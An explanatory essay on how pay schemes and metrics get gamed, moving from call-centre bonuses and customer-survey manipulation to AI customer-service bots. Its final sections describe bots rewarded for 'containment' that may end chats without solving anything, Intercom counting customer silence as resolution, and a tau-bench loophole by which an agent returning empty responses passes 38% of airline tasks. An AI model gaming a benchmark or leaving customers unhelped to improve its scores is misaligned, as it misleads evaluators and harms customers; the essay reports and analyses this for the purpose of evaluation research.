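### Envelopes packed for 20 cents each

Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, got quite different results when they hired temporary workers to prepare a charity's fundraising letters. All the workers had to match letters with address labels, insert the right materials and look up each address in a long list. Some earned a flat $9 an hour, while the others earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope, or about $10.60 an hour at the usual pace. The workers did not know that staff would later check every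 envelope for 12 kinds of error.

The 31 workers on piece rates packed about 13 envelopes an hour and the 35 on flat pay about 14, a difference that could easily be chance. The piece-rate workers made fewer errors in the tedious address check, 0.20 per envelope compared with 0.49 on flat pay. Neither result matches the multitask model's prediction of more envelopes and more errors under the piece rate.

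They also made only a tenth as many critical errors, such as putting one household's letter in another's envelope, but this is weaker evidence than the fall in address errors. Flat-pay workers averaged 0.034 critical errors per envelope, and the spread was so wide that one worker who got nearly every envelope wrong could account for most of that average. In another comparison from the same project, which shared some of these flat-pay sessions, the flat-pay average was only 0.005.

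Al-Ubaydli and colleagues explain the result by what workers could infer from their pay. A temporary worker doesn't know how closely a new employer will check the work. Because an employer who pays by the envelope must count the envelopes, the piece rate acts partly as a warning that the employer may also be looking for mistakes.

In a laboratory game at the University of California, San Diego, students played managers and workers. A quarter of the managers could detect poor quality and introduce a piece rate for free, while the rest could not detect it and had to pay to introduce one. In one version, a computer picked the pay scheme at random, so workers could learn nothing about their manager from it. Workers chose an average quality of 1.2 under piece rates and 1.4 under flat pay, on a scale from 1 to 2, as the multitask model predicts. When managers chose the pay scheme themselves, those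 who could detect poor quality usually picked piece rates and the others almost never did. Workers then chose an average quality of 1.8 under piece rates and 1.3 under flat pay.

The game shows that the explanation can work, though its designers built in the link between counting output and detecting faults. Gratitude for the higher pay could also explain the careful work, but when Al-Ubaydli and colleagues gave some envelope packers a surprise raise to $18 an hour, their work barely changed. A simpler explanation may be that workers expected to be invited back for the second day only if their first day was satisfactory. Quantity also never rose, which makes it hard to find a trade of quality for quantity.

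The warning would probably wear off in a call centre. Timing calls costs the employer nothing extra, so a bonus for short calls is little evidence of whether anyone listens to them, and agents soon learn how often a supervisor listens.

### A manager who can see the count

The problem may arise even when workers aren't paid directly for quantity. Dadon and Zultan (2023), in *Missing the forest for the trees*, had 166 students at Ben-Gurion University in Israel play managers and workers. Workers had 60 seconds per round to add up sets of three two-digit numbers. Each correct answer earned money for the manager, who then saw an imperfect report of the worker's performance and decided what bonus to pay.

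Half the time, the report gave the true number of correct answers. Otherwise it gave a random number between 1 and an upper limit. The limit was always 7 in one treatment, and in the other it was the total number of answers the worker had submitted, right or wrong. In the second treatment, typing nonsense could therefore make the worker look better. Managers tended to pay more for higher numbers.

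With the fixed limit, workers submitted about 6.3 answers per round and got 4.6 right. When the total could affect the report, they submitted about three more and got roughly 0.4 fewer right (0.3 in some of the analyses). The number of answers rose by about half, while the number of correct answers fell by about 8% and the share that were correct dropped from 73% to 45%. Workers made themselves look more productive by typing random answers to skip problems, which took about two seconds per problem, compared with around seven to solve one.

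The loss of correct answers depended on the order of the treatments. Workers who started with the count influencing the report gave more correct answers when Dadon and Zultan removed that influence. Workers who started without it gave many more answers when it was added, with no significant loss of correct ones. Dadon and Zultan suggest that a few random answers may take too little time to do much harm. The experiment is better evidence that people inflate a visible count than that inflating it always damages their real work.

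### False claims and rare audits

Sometimes the score depends on what workers say they have done. Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor studied this in 2002 at an American telemarketing company. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, 768 employees phoned potential donors to ask for contributions to a nonprofit. Employees reported their own successes. The company audited some of those claims, and the experiment varied how often it did so.

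In the standard economic view, a purely self-interested employee lies whenever lying earns money on average. Suppose a false claim earns $1 if nobody checks it and costs the employee $9 if somebody does. If the employer audits a fraction *p* of claims, each false claim earns an average of (1 − *p*) − 9*p* dollars, which is positive when *p* is below 10%. Such an employee would stay honest at an audit rate of 12% and lie at every opportunity at 8%.

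Some employees cheated more when audits became rarer. But a substantial proportion did not change their behaviour, and how employees responded was related to how well they thought the company treated them. A company that cuts its audits will therefore usually see more false claims, but fewer than if everyone decided whether to cheat by weighing the chance of being caught.

The form of the bonus also matters. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* describes another experiment with donor calls, in which over 80 workers made more than 6,500 calls. Paying workers according to their rank against each other raised productivity compared with a fixed wage. It also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of colleagues, since a worker can move up a ranking by making someone else do worse.

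### Zhan and Ward's pay for speed and quality

Dongyuan Zhan and Amy Ward used queueing theory to study call-centre pay. Most queueing models treat an agent's speed as fixed, but in theirs agents choose how fast to work, and working faster lowers quality. The employer sets pay, staffing and call routing together. Zhan and Ward found that a simple piece-rate scheme, with pay depending on both speed and quality, could lead self-interested agents to choose the speed that was best for the whole centre.

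Suppose an agent who takes *s* calls an hour makes a mistake on *s*% of them. If the employer pays $1 a call and doesn't penalize mistakes, the agent earns the most by working as fast as possible. If the employer also deducts $5 for each mistake, hourly pay is *s* − *s*²/20 dollars, which is highest at ten calls an hour. At that speed the agent earns $10 for the calls and loses $5 for one mistake, leaving $5. At 12 calls an hour, pay falls to $4.80. If the penalty equals what a mistake costs the employer, the speed that earns the agent the most is also the best speed for the employer.

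UCL School of Management's *New research reveals the best way to pay call centre workers* recommends scrapping the hourly wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom favour a fixed wage, but their case depends on quality being unmeasurable, while Zhan and Ward assume that pay can depend on quality. The notice quotes Zhan as saying that employees paid by the call often ring customers only to hang up. That would link pay to hang-ups more clearly than the Israeli bank case, where agents hung up because they wanted a rest, but the research is theoretical and the notice gives no figures.

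Finding the mistakes is the difficult part. If supervisors check 2% of calls, they would have to charge $250 for each mistake they find to have the same average effect as charging $5 for every mistake. No agent on a typical wage would accept that, and one unlucky check could wipe out a week's pay. A centre that checks only a small sample is therefore closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's model than to Zhan and Ward's.

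### When quality suffers most

Workers seem to sacrifice quality for quantity most when nobody can trace poor work to the person who did it. In an earlier experiment at one of the same Chinese factories, managers could observe the quality of the work, and Hossain and List found that a quantity bonus did not reduce it. Hong and colleagues also cite a study of academic referees whom a journal paid to send in their reports on time. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their comments to the authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

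IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* describes how Safelite, an American car-glass company, moved its windshield installers to piece rates. Productivity rose by over 40% within a year, but the quality of installations fell. Safelite then required installers to repair their own defective work before taking new jobs. It didn't have to measure quality separately, because installers who did bad work lost time they could have spent on paid jobs. A call centre could copy this by sending repeat callers back to the agent who first dealt with them, whereas at Dell they nearly always reached someone new.

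The effect does not always appear, even where the theory seems to fit best. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in Kenya and India in which performance pay for teachers improved the rewarded results without harming the unrewarded ones that researchers measured. By contrast, in US nursing homes, where no one's bonus had changed, inspectors recorded a significant deterioration on quality measures that the government did not publish, while published measures improved. According to IZA World of Labor, the researchers could not tell whether residents were worse off overall.

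The effect of a bonus also depends on how much slack there is and how easy the shortcuts are. A handle-time bonus is likely to do the most damage among agents who previously earned only an hourly wage and whose supervisors rarely listen to their calls. Even then, hanging up on callers is risky, because a string of five-second calls stands out in the telephone records. Half-answers are much harder to spot, so if a centre starts looking for hang-ups but keeps the bonus, some agents will probably switch to giving half-answers.

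## Two call centres that paid for something other than speed

When a bonus for short calls leads to incomplete answers, managers can instead pay for several results at once, so that nobody gains by neglecting one of them, or pay for good customer ratings. An insurance company in Norway began paying for a mixture of results in 2001 and kept adjusting the mixture for four years. A telephone company in the Netherlands switched to paying for customer ratings alone in 2011. Economists later studied both companies' records.

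### How the insurer's bonus worked

The insurer's agents answered questions about policies, updated customers' records and sold insurance, taking about 35 calls a day. *Pay and performance in a customer service centre* (Aarbu and Torsvik, 2006) followed nine teams of roughly ten agents each. Managers wanted more sales, but they feared that a bonus for sales alone would tempt agents to leave phones ringing and to hurry customers who only had a question. This is an example of the multitask problem. The bonus they negotiated with the union was therefore based on sales, speed and customers' opinions.

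Each team had a sales budget and earned nothing unless it sold more than 102% of that budget. Above that level, each member received 1,250 kroner, rising in steps to a maximum of 2,500 kroner at 130% of the budget. Every policy counted as one sale, whatever its premium.

The insurer then ranked the teams by calls answered per hour logged on to the phone system, and by the grades from 1 to 7 that a random sample of customers gave them, and added the two ranks together. It multiplied the sales bonus by four for the best third of teams and by three for the middle third, and left it unchanged for the bottom third. An agent could earn a bonus of up to 10,000 kroner, about 15% of three months' pay.

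A team that came top for speed and customer grades but sold 101% of its budget missed the sales hurdle, so its members got no bonus. With a few more sales, they would have received 5,000 kroner each, or about a week's pay. A team that expected to miss its sales target therefore had no bonus to gain from speed or good service.

### Sick leave, discounts and careless contracts

A team with an agent off sick would struggle to reach its target. From the start, the insurer credited a team with an average agent's sales for anyone away more than ten days. In 2002 the union won the same credit for shorter absences, provided the agent had a medical certificate. That year, certified short-term sick leave came to 10.2% in the customer service unit and 3.3% in other divisions. Aarbu and Torsvik find it hard to explain the gap without the 2002 change.

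The credit could make absence profitable. If a team averaged 12 sales per agent in a week and an agent who would have made 8 stayed at home, the credit raised the team's total by four. But the records of short-term leave begin only in 2002, so they can't be compared with earlier years. Part of the gap may also be due to paperwork, because agents who were ill anyway now had a reason to get a certificate.

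In 2003 managers added two measures of whether the sales were making money: the size of a team's discounts and its claims ratio, the share of premium income that the insurer pays out in claims. Every policy counted the same, so agents could easily sell more by offering discounts or by selling to people who were likely to make claims. Together the new measures made up half of a team's ranking, and speed and customer grades fell to a quarter each. The claims ratio covered policies sold over the previous year, and managers dropped it after about a year, just when it would have begun to reflect sales made under the new rule.

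The insurer also bought another company's Scandinavian customers that year and asked its agents to transfer those customers' policies to its system. The agents were reluctant, saying the work would stop them from reaching their sales targets. Managers then agreed to count every transferred policy as a sale. For about half a year, calls per sale were roughly a quarter lower than before the bonus, but much of the apparent improvement came from entering transferred policies into the system.

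In the second quarter of 2004, negotiations with the union broke down over sick leave, and managers imposed their own scheme. They abolished the credit for absences and the ranking of teams, and made half of the sales bonus depend on each agent's own sales. They also replaced the measures of speed and profitability with the rate at which customers renewed their policies and a count of omissions and mistakes in the contracts that agents sent out. The count was meant to stop agents from rushing the paperwork.

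Three months later, managers dropped the count of mistakes and raised the individual share of the sales bonus to 75%. They also brought back a weaker reward for speed. When callers were waiting too long, agents earned an extra 250 kroner a week if their team averaged more than 5.2 calls an hour.

These amendments are good evidence of what managers suspected agents were doing, but they don't show how common discounting, poor risks or careless contracts were. Aarbu and Torsvik, one of whom attended most of the managers' meetings about the scheme, say that managers made several of the amendments on a hunch. The company had figures on profitability and mistakes but did not analyse them properly before changing the rules, partly because the analysis was costly. Managers may also have wanted to look decisive.

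### Logging off to look faster

The bonus did increase sales. Teams sold about 15% more in the autumns of 2001 to 2004 than in the autumn of 2000, but some had also taken on new staff, so Aarbu and Torsvik prefer to count the calls it took to sell one policy. They allowed for changes in demand by using sales through the insurer's other channels, where the bonus did not apply. After this adjustment, agents needed about 11% fewer calls per sale in the second quarter of 2001 than before the bonus. The improvement grew for a year and then shrank, and by the end of 2002 it was under 3%, which could easily be chance. The comparison also relies on only 15 weeks of data from before the bonus.

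The phone records give the clearest evidence of gaming. These are weekly averages per team for the last 15 weeks of each year:

| Year | Calls answered | Hours logged on | Calls per logged-on hour | Calls per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 (before the bonus) | 894 | 218 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| 2001 | 999 | 228 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 2002 | 960 | 205 | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| 2003 | 853 | 171 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 2004 | 880 | 206 | 4.3 | 6.6 |

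Between 2000 and 2003 the teams' speed score rose by 21%, although they answered 5% fewer calls. They managed this by logging on for 22% fewer hours. Suppose an agent answers 30 calls in six hours, a score of 5. If the agent logs off for one of those hours and answers only 27 calls, the score rises to 5.4. The insurer had told agents to stay logged on during short breaks, but the bonus gave them a reason not to. Callers waited much longer to get through.

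The agents did not cause all of this. Incoming calls rose by 31% between 2000 and 2003, so queues would have lengthened anyway, and agents with a permanent queue have fewer idle minutes between calls. But longer queues do not explain why agents spent less time on the phones. Aarbu and Torsvik note that hours logged on rose again by about 15% (closer to 13% in their regression table) after managers cut the reward for speed in 2004. They take this as a sign that agents had been logging off to improve their scores.

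The timing fits this explanation, but managers had also changed other parts of the bonus. Agents now earned more from their own sales, which they could only make on the phone, and teams no longer received a credit for members who stayed at home. Either change could have brought people back to their desks. In all three explanations, agents were responding to the details of how the bonus was calculated, but only one concerns the speed score.

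The agents did not exploit the scheme out of resentment towards their employer. The bonus added about 7% to their existing pay on average. In a survey a year later, around 80% of respondents said it had made their work more satisfying, and staff turnover fell from about 20% to well under 10%. Aarbu and Torsvik asked whether people would refrain from exploiting a scheme because it was generous and negotiated, and found little sign that they did. When managers imposed terms that the union opposed, agents did not retaliate by selling less. Calls per sale fell further, probably because agents no longer had to share most of the reward for a sale with their team.

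It is harder to say whether the extra measures protected customers, because the insurer had no customer grades from before 2001 and no comparable team worked for a bonus based on sales alone. Agents might have neglected service even more under such a bonus. The insurer's experience does show that a supporting measure can have its own loophole. Calls per logged-on hour was meant to keep the phones answered, but agents could improve it by answering fewer calls.

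Adding a measure can also make agents overcorrect. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* describes an online experiment in which people played call-centre agents who earned a bonus for each request they resolved and might pay a penalty for each one they transferred. The incentives mostly had the intended effect, but participants overreacted to the penalty and kept requests they should have transferred. A centre that penalised transfers to fix a problem like Dell's could therefore leave customers stuck with agents who can't help them.

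### A bonus for ratings alone

Customer ratings seem like a simpler answer, since customers often know whether a call has helped. *Customer Satisfaction Incentives* (Hauser, Simester and Wernerfelt, 1994) gives a reason for paying staff by them. Employees may care less about the long term than their company does. An agent who annoys a customer today may have left before that customer cancels, but a rating gives the company an early sign of how the agent is treating people.

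Bain & Company, a consultancy that shares the trademark on the net promoter score, recommends putting that score ahead of handle time. It cites the Australian bank Westpac, which still tracks handle time but treats the customer score as its most important measure. It also cites an unnamed telecom company where longer calls led to happier customers and fewer follow-up calls, while the cost per call stayed the same. The unchanged cost per call is odd if the calls were longer. Bain has a commercial interest in the score, so independent evidence is more useful.

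*Making the right call* (Clemens and Sauermann, 2025) studied a Dutch call centre owned by a multinational telephone company. Until March 2011, team leaders graded each agent once a year, usually giving most weight to handle time and customer satisfaction. The grade determined the agent's pay rise and annual bonus. From April 2011, the bonus depended only on the net promoter score and was paid quarterly.

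Surveyors rang a random sample of customers and asked how likely they were, after their call with an agent, to recommend the company to family and friends. In the months before the change, 21% of answers were a 9 or 10 and 44% were between 0 and 6, so the score was about −22 on a scale from −100 to 100. Agents who passed the lowest of four thresholds earned a bonus of 4.8% of their quarterly pay, and the higher thresholds brought 8%, 10% and 12%. Agents knew the thresholds in advance and could check their own score at any time.

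New employees on probation, temporary agency staff and agents with fewer than 60 ratings in a quarter did not qualify for this individual bonus and instead got one based on their whole department's score. Of the 388 agents in the study, 103 qualified at some point, some in April 2011 and others later, when they moved from an agency to a regular contract or reached six months of employment. Clemens and Sauermann compared the change in each agent's results after qualifying with the change over the same months among agents who never qualified.

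On average, the individual bonus had no detectable effect on ratings. The estimated effect was a fall of 0.008 on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, far too small to distinguish from chance. But calls, which had averaged 333 seconds, became 25.5 seconds longer. If every agent slowed down by that much, the centre would need nearly 8% more staff to handle the same calls. Eligible agents also worked about an hour and a half less per week than the comparison would predict. Clemens and Sauermann suggest that these agents were avoiding long hours because tired agents get worse ratings.

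These estimates may understate the new scheme's total effect. Agents in the comparison group also had a bonus for customer ratings, although they shared it with their department. Across the whole sample, the proportion of ratings between 0 and 6 fell from 44% to 38% after the change. If some of that improvement came from agents in both groups focusing more on ratings, comparing the groups would not measure it.

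### Skilled and less skilled agents

The average combined different results for more and less skilled agents. Clemens and Sauermann ranked everyone by ratings and speed over the six months before the change, and split them into two halves. Among the more skilled half, the individual bonus raised ratings by 0.051, or about 11%, without making calls any longer. On the usual scale, this would raise their net promoter score from about −10 to about 0. Among the less skilled half, calls became 38 seconds longer and ratings did not improve. The estimated effect on their ratings was negative, and it was statistically significant in several of the researchers' alternative calculations.

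When the agents are divided into quarters by skill, only the top quarter clearly improved its ratings. The less skilled half took longer on calls as a group, but the increase came from the second-lowest quarter. Calls in the lowest quarter, if anything, became shorter, though that estimate is very uncertain.

Clemens and Sauermann offer two readings of the longer calls. The less skilled agents may have been trying to earn the bonus by taking more care, without knowing how to turn the extra time into better ratings. Or they may have seen that the thresholds were out of reach and stopped worrying about speed, which no longer affected their bonus. The surveyors asked customers whether their problems had been solved, but Clemens and Sauermann use the answers only to check their measure of skill and do not report whether the bonus changed them. Dell's longer calls apparently reduced repeat calls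 enough to justify the extra time, and the same could be true here even though ratings stayed flat.

There are also doubts about the estimates. The method assumes that eligible and ineligible agents would have followed the same trend without the bonus. This looks reasonable for ratings, but the two groups' call lengths had already diverged in some earlier months, especially among the more skilled agents. Clemens and Sauermann got similar results with another method, which showed no significant divergence in the six months before agents qualified. When they kept only the 249 agents who had worked there both before and after the change, the less skilled agents' calls were still 37 seconds longer, but the skilled agents' gain in ratings shrank to 0.041 and was no longer statistically significant.

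Luck may have exaggerated the contrast too. Agents who happened to get generous customers during the six months before the bonus would count as skilled and then slip back, while unlucky ones would count as less skilled and then recover. This would cancel out if it happened equally among eligible and ineligible agents. But the ineligible agents had fewer rated calls, and their scores varied nearly twice as widely, so luck probably had more influence on where they ranked. The skilled ones among them would slip back further, making the eligible skilled agents look better by comparison, and the less skilled ones would recover more, making the eligible less skilled agents look worse. The ratings showed this same pattern, but the published figures don't show how much of it luck could explain.

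Chance also affected the bonus. An agent needed at least 60 ratings a quarter to qualify for an individual bonus. With only 60 ratings, and with customers' opinions as divided as they were at this centre, a net promoter score will typically be about 10 points above or below its true level. The two lowest bonus thresholds were 10 points apart and the others only 5, so a run of cheerful customers could lift an agent by one or two steps with no change in the agent's work.

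According to Bain & Company's *Your best employees work for love not money*, call-centre agents at St George Bank in Australia thought it unfair to tie their pay to a score that changed so much. ICMI's *Survey Results Should Not be an Agent Incentive*, written for the call-centre trade, also objects that good agents can lose out because of a company's faulty processes.

### Asking the customer for a ten

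Surveyors at the Dutch company chose customers at random, and agents could not tell which calls the survey would cover, so it was difficult to manipulate. Surveys at many companies are much easier to manipulate. In Harvard Business Review's *The dangers of linking pay to customer feedback*, the Bain consultant Rob Markey describes a shop assistant who circled the survey invitation on some customers' receipts, evidently the happy ones, and promised herself an award if they mentioned her name. A car salesman told Markey that a single answer below 10 on either of two questions could cost him his bonus. At the car-rental company Enterprise, some branches were rumoured to have changed a digit or two in unhappy customers' phone numbers so that surveyors could not reach them.

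In 2007, the website TrueDelta polled about 1,700 new-car buyers on what the dealer had said about the manufacturer's satisfaction survey. Ensing's *Let me help you with that* reports that roughly 45% described some attempt to influence their answers. Of those polled, 28% said the dealer had asked for perfect scores without begging, 8% said the dealer had begged for them, and 9% had been told that a bonus depended on them. Only 2% said the dealer had wanted to fill in the survey for them.

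The most common request, which 36% of buyers reported, was to let the dealer handle any problems instead of mentioning them in the survey. Ensing, whose employer ran such surveys for car makers, points out that this could be good customer service. If the dealer doesn't then fix the problem, though, the request is a way to keep complaints off the record. Ensing had also heard of dealers who refused to sell cars to people they expected to give bad scores, which is harder to defend.

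There is less evidence about telephone agents than about dealers. Mindful (2024), which supplies customer survey software, advises call centres to check whether agents are sending surveys only to callers who had a good experience. This advice suggests that the practice is familiar but does not show how often it happens. According to Federal News Network's *Postal Service employee manipulation schemes impacted customer service scores, report finds* (2026), the US Postal Service's inspector general found that employees' widespread manipulation of customer surveys had contributed to a sharp rise in satisfaction scores.

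Begging can also make the customer's experience worse. Jones, Taylor and Reynolds (2014), in *The effect of requests for positive evaluations on customer satisfaction ratings*, had people imagine a visit to a shop. Those who imagined a salesperson asking for a good evaluation rated their satisfaction at 6.82 out of 9, compared with 7.23 for those who did not, according to a summary in Dawn's *Resist temptation to ask customers for glowing reviews* (2014). The difference is modest, and the visit was imaginary. A real customer who knows that an employee's bonus is at stake may well give a high score out of pity and still leave annoyed.

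Even an honest rating covers only what the customer can judge. A caller knows whether an agent was friendly, but may not find out for years that the agent sold them the wrong insurance. *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (Fay and Kozehgaran, 2025) warns that companies that rely too heavily on ratings of the service experience can overlook the quality that matters most to customers in the long run. An agent at the Norwegian insurer could have earned a 7 out of 7 for a pleasant call and then sent out a contract full of mistakes. Users who rate an AI assistant's answers have a similar problem when they can't check the facts.

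Even people who sell these scores disagree about using them to set pay. Bain & Company's *10s are good* calls linking front-line pay to survey scores "the first mistake". Markey, who co-wrote a book promoting the net promoter score, thinks most companies should eventually tie pay to the score, once it is reliable and staff understand how to influence it honestly. Markey cites Enterprise, which improved its methods over time and treats manipulation as grounds for dismissal.

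Ensing recommends larger samples, several measures and smaller steps between levels of pay, so that it isn't worth dealers' while to pressure any single customer. The insurer's experience suggests that the extra measures would also need monitoring. Ensing's most practical suggestion is to run two separate surveys, one to set rewards and one to find out what needs fixing. Dealers might still manipulate the survey that determines their pay, but by distorting the other they would only hide their own problems from themselves.

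## Customer-service chatbots judged by speed and resolution rate

Chatbots and voice bots now do some of the work that call-centre agents used to do. The usual motives for agents to hang up on customers are earning a bonus and getting a rest, and neither applies to a bot. But the companies that sell and buy bots have money at stake, and they often judge a bot by how quickly its conversations end and whether they end without a human agent.

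### Klarna's two-minute chats

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's technology early in 2024. After a month, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna reported that customers were resolving their issues in under 2 minutes, down from 11, with 25% fewer repeat enquiries and satisfaction on a par with human agents. It expected the assistant to add about $40 million to profit that year.

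The fall in repeat enquiries matters most, because half-answers would normally increase them. A fall of 25% suggests that the assistant was not just getting rid of people. However, customers who gave up would not have enquired again either, and a month is a short time to judge by.

The comparison of 2 minutes with 11 is harder to interpret, since the assistant probably got the easier chats. Suppose human agents used to take 6 minutes on each of the easier two-thirds of chats and 21 minutes on each of the rest, for an average of 11. If the assistant finishes the easier ones in 2 minutes, it saves 4 minutes a chat, not 9. The human agents' average rises to 21 minutes, although they are working at the same speed as before.

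Klarna's staffing figure also implies a smaller saving. If a full-time agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents work 112,000 hours, or about 3 minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Both the 3 minutes and the 11 minutes could be right, because agents can handle several chats at once and customers take time to reply. In that case, the 11 minutes measure how long a customer spent on a chat and are a poor measure of how much work it took an agent.

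In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when organising its customer service, and that quality had suffered. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* notes that Klarna rehired some of its human service staff.

Siemiatkowski's remark was a judgement about priorities. It doesn't show that the 2024 figures were wrong or that repeat enquiries went back up. His regret is compatible with the figures because an average can hide bad service for a minority. If 90 of every 100 customers rate the assistant 4.5 out of 5 and the other 10 rate it 3.5, the average is 4.4. Human agents who get 4.4 from everyone have the same average without leaving a tenth of their customers noticeably worse off.

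### When silence counts as a resolution

Intercom, a software company, sells a support chatbot called Fin and has charged its business customers for each conversation Fin resolves. Intercom's *Update to Fin performance metrics* defines the resolution rate as the number of conversations Fin resolved divided by the number it was involved in.

The hard part is deciding which conversations Fin resolved. In *What is considered a good Fin resolution rate*, a thread on Intercom's forum, a support engineer said that a conversation counts as resolved if the customer clicks "that helped", or leaves without replying or asking anything else. According to a forum user, the silence must last 24 hours. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* calls a resolution "hard" if the customer confirms it and "soft" if the customer just leaves.

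Here is an invented set of 100 conversations:

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Customer clicked "that helped" | 15 |
| Customer left silently with the problem solved | 25 |
| Customer left silently and gave up | 12 |
| Customer left silently and phoned the company two days later | 8 |
| Customer asked for a person | 30 |
| Fin never had a chance to answer | 10 |

Fin solved 40 of these problems. Counting only confirmed resolutions gives a rate of 15%, which is too low because most satisfied customers close the window without confirming anything. Counting the 45 silent customers as well gives 60%. Intercom now also excludes conversations in which Fin had no chance to answer. That is reasonable for judging Fin's answers, but it raises the rate to 67% even though Fin has solved no more problems.

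*Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), another forum post, notes that Intercom stops counting a conversation as resolved if the customer reopens it. If the eight people who phoned had returned to the chat instead, the resolution rate would be 58%. Someone would have to match phone records with chat records to identify them. Dell's seven-day rule had a similar gap, and 24 hours is a much shorter period to check.

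The support engineer said a good starting rate was 30% to 50%, and Anthropic, whose Claude models Fin has used, has advertised a rate of 51% before any customisation. Services with the same rate could be quite different, depending on how many of the silent customers were satisfied. One forum user reported that confirmed resolutions rose from 15% to almost 30% after Fin generated its own reference material from the company's past conversations. This is better evidence of improvement than a rise in the number of silent customers, because customers had to actively confirm these resolutions.

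Some of Intercom's customers have objected to paying for conversations that count as resolved because the customer did not ask for more help. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, the user bosbeest describes staff who notice that Fin has given a wrong answer and correct it before the customer can ask for a person. The customer then has no reason to ask for one, so Fin gets credit for the resolution. At an event in May 2025, Intercom said that it would not bill for a conversation if a human colleague replied after Fin. It later withdrew this in a reply to bosbeest in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, explaining that billing depends on whether the customer asks for further help.

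This resembles Dell's pay-per-call contracts with outside call centres. A vendor that charges per resolution earns the same whether a customer gives up or is satisfied, at least until the company notices and cancels. However, the complaints are about billing and don't show that Intercom designed Fin to wear people down. Intercom has since started charging for "outcomes", which it counts when Fin completes an action the business set it up to perform. A completed action, such as a refund, is easier to verify than a resolution inferred from a customer's silence, though it may not be what the customer needed.

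The obvious way to check whether a chatbot solved a problem is to count how many customers come back. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a customer asked Intercom for this measure, pointing out that even someone who clicks "that helped" may discover later that it didn't. Intercom has marked the request as released. In a trade article, *Your WEM Strategy Isn't Improving Engagement*, Carter (2026) warns that a bot rewarded for speed or "containment" (keeping customers away from human staff) may end a conversation neatly without solving anything. Carter gives no figures on how often this happens.

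### Fewer calls at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because of a new AI voice bot. According to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The staff's union, the Finance Sector Union, disputed this in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, which reports that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

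The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The union said managers admitted they had not properly considered that a rise in calls would continue for months.

Both sides could have been right about the calls. If the bot took 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more than before, staff would still have had 1,000 more to answer. The bank needed to know how many calls its staff would get in the coming months, and it could not work that out from the number the bot had taken.

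Even if the figure is accurate, 2,000 calls a week seems a weak basis for cutting 45 jobs. It comes to about nine calls per person per working day, whereas agents at the Norwegian insurer took about 35. At that rate, 11 or 12 people could handle all 2,000 calls. This is only a rough check, because the bank's calls may have been longer and the 45 employees may have had other duties.

The reversal is better evidence of a planning mistake than of gaming. It does not show that the bot failed its callers. Neither side published how many callers hung up on the bot or rang again, so the extra calls may have been unrelated to it.

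### Passing an airline test by doing nothing

Developers also compare service agents before deployment, often with τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which the AI company Sierra launched in June 2024. One AI model plays a customer, who might want to change a flight. The agent being tested has the airline's written policy and tools for looking up and changing records in a mock database. Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as changes to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse.

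The airline score for each task is a product of two checks:

score = *d* × *c*

Here *d* is 1 if the final database exactly matches the one that the answer key's actions would produce, and 0 otherwise. The other check, *c*, is 1 if the agent told the customer every fact on the task's list of required information. Nothing else affects the score. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses these airline tasks, also has an AI judge record whether the agent followed the policy, but leaves this out of the score so that its results stay comparable with the original.

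Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. When a customer wants to change a non-refundable ticket, the correct final database is the same as the starting one. The empty responses leave the database unchanged, so *d* is 1. If the task also has no required information, *c* is automatically 1 and the agent passes. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks (19 out of 50), compared with 35% for an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that recited the entire database could pass a few more, because some tasks require only that certain text appear somewhere in its messages.

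A real customer treated like this would be no better off than the bank customers whose calls ended within ten seconds. However, Zhu and colleagues built their agent to expose the flaw, and did not catch a developer exploiting it to climb a ranking. Including requests that the agent should refuse makes sense, since an agent that agrees to everything would be expensive for an airline. The mistake was treating an unchanged database as proof that the agent had understood and refused the request.

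The flaw makes middling scores hard to interpret. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared 14 models and reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 of the 50 airline tasks (54%). If it passed all 19 tasks that need no action, it completed only 8 of the other 31. If it passed just 10 of the 19, it completed 17 of the other 31.

At least seven of the 14 models scored below 38%, so they would have done better by staying silent. A silent agent can't lose marks by making changes it shouldn't. The software around the model also affects scores a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30% in the 14-model comparison but 60% in the tests in *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026).

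### Repairs to the test

Later versions only partly closed the gap. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added tasks about faulty mobile phones and verified that each problem remained unsolved until every step of the solution was complete, so an agent that does nothing fails all of them. But it kept the original database and information checks for the airline tasks.

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, corrected many of the answer keys. One key had required the agent to give a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allowed this only after the customer had changed or cancelled the booking. The corrected key rightly requires no change to the database, so the silent agent, which changes nothing, can now pass this task too.

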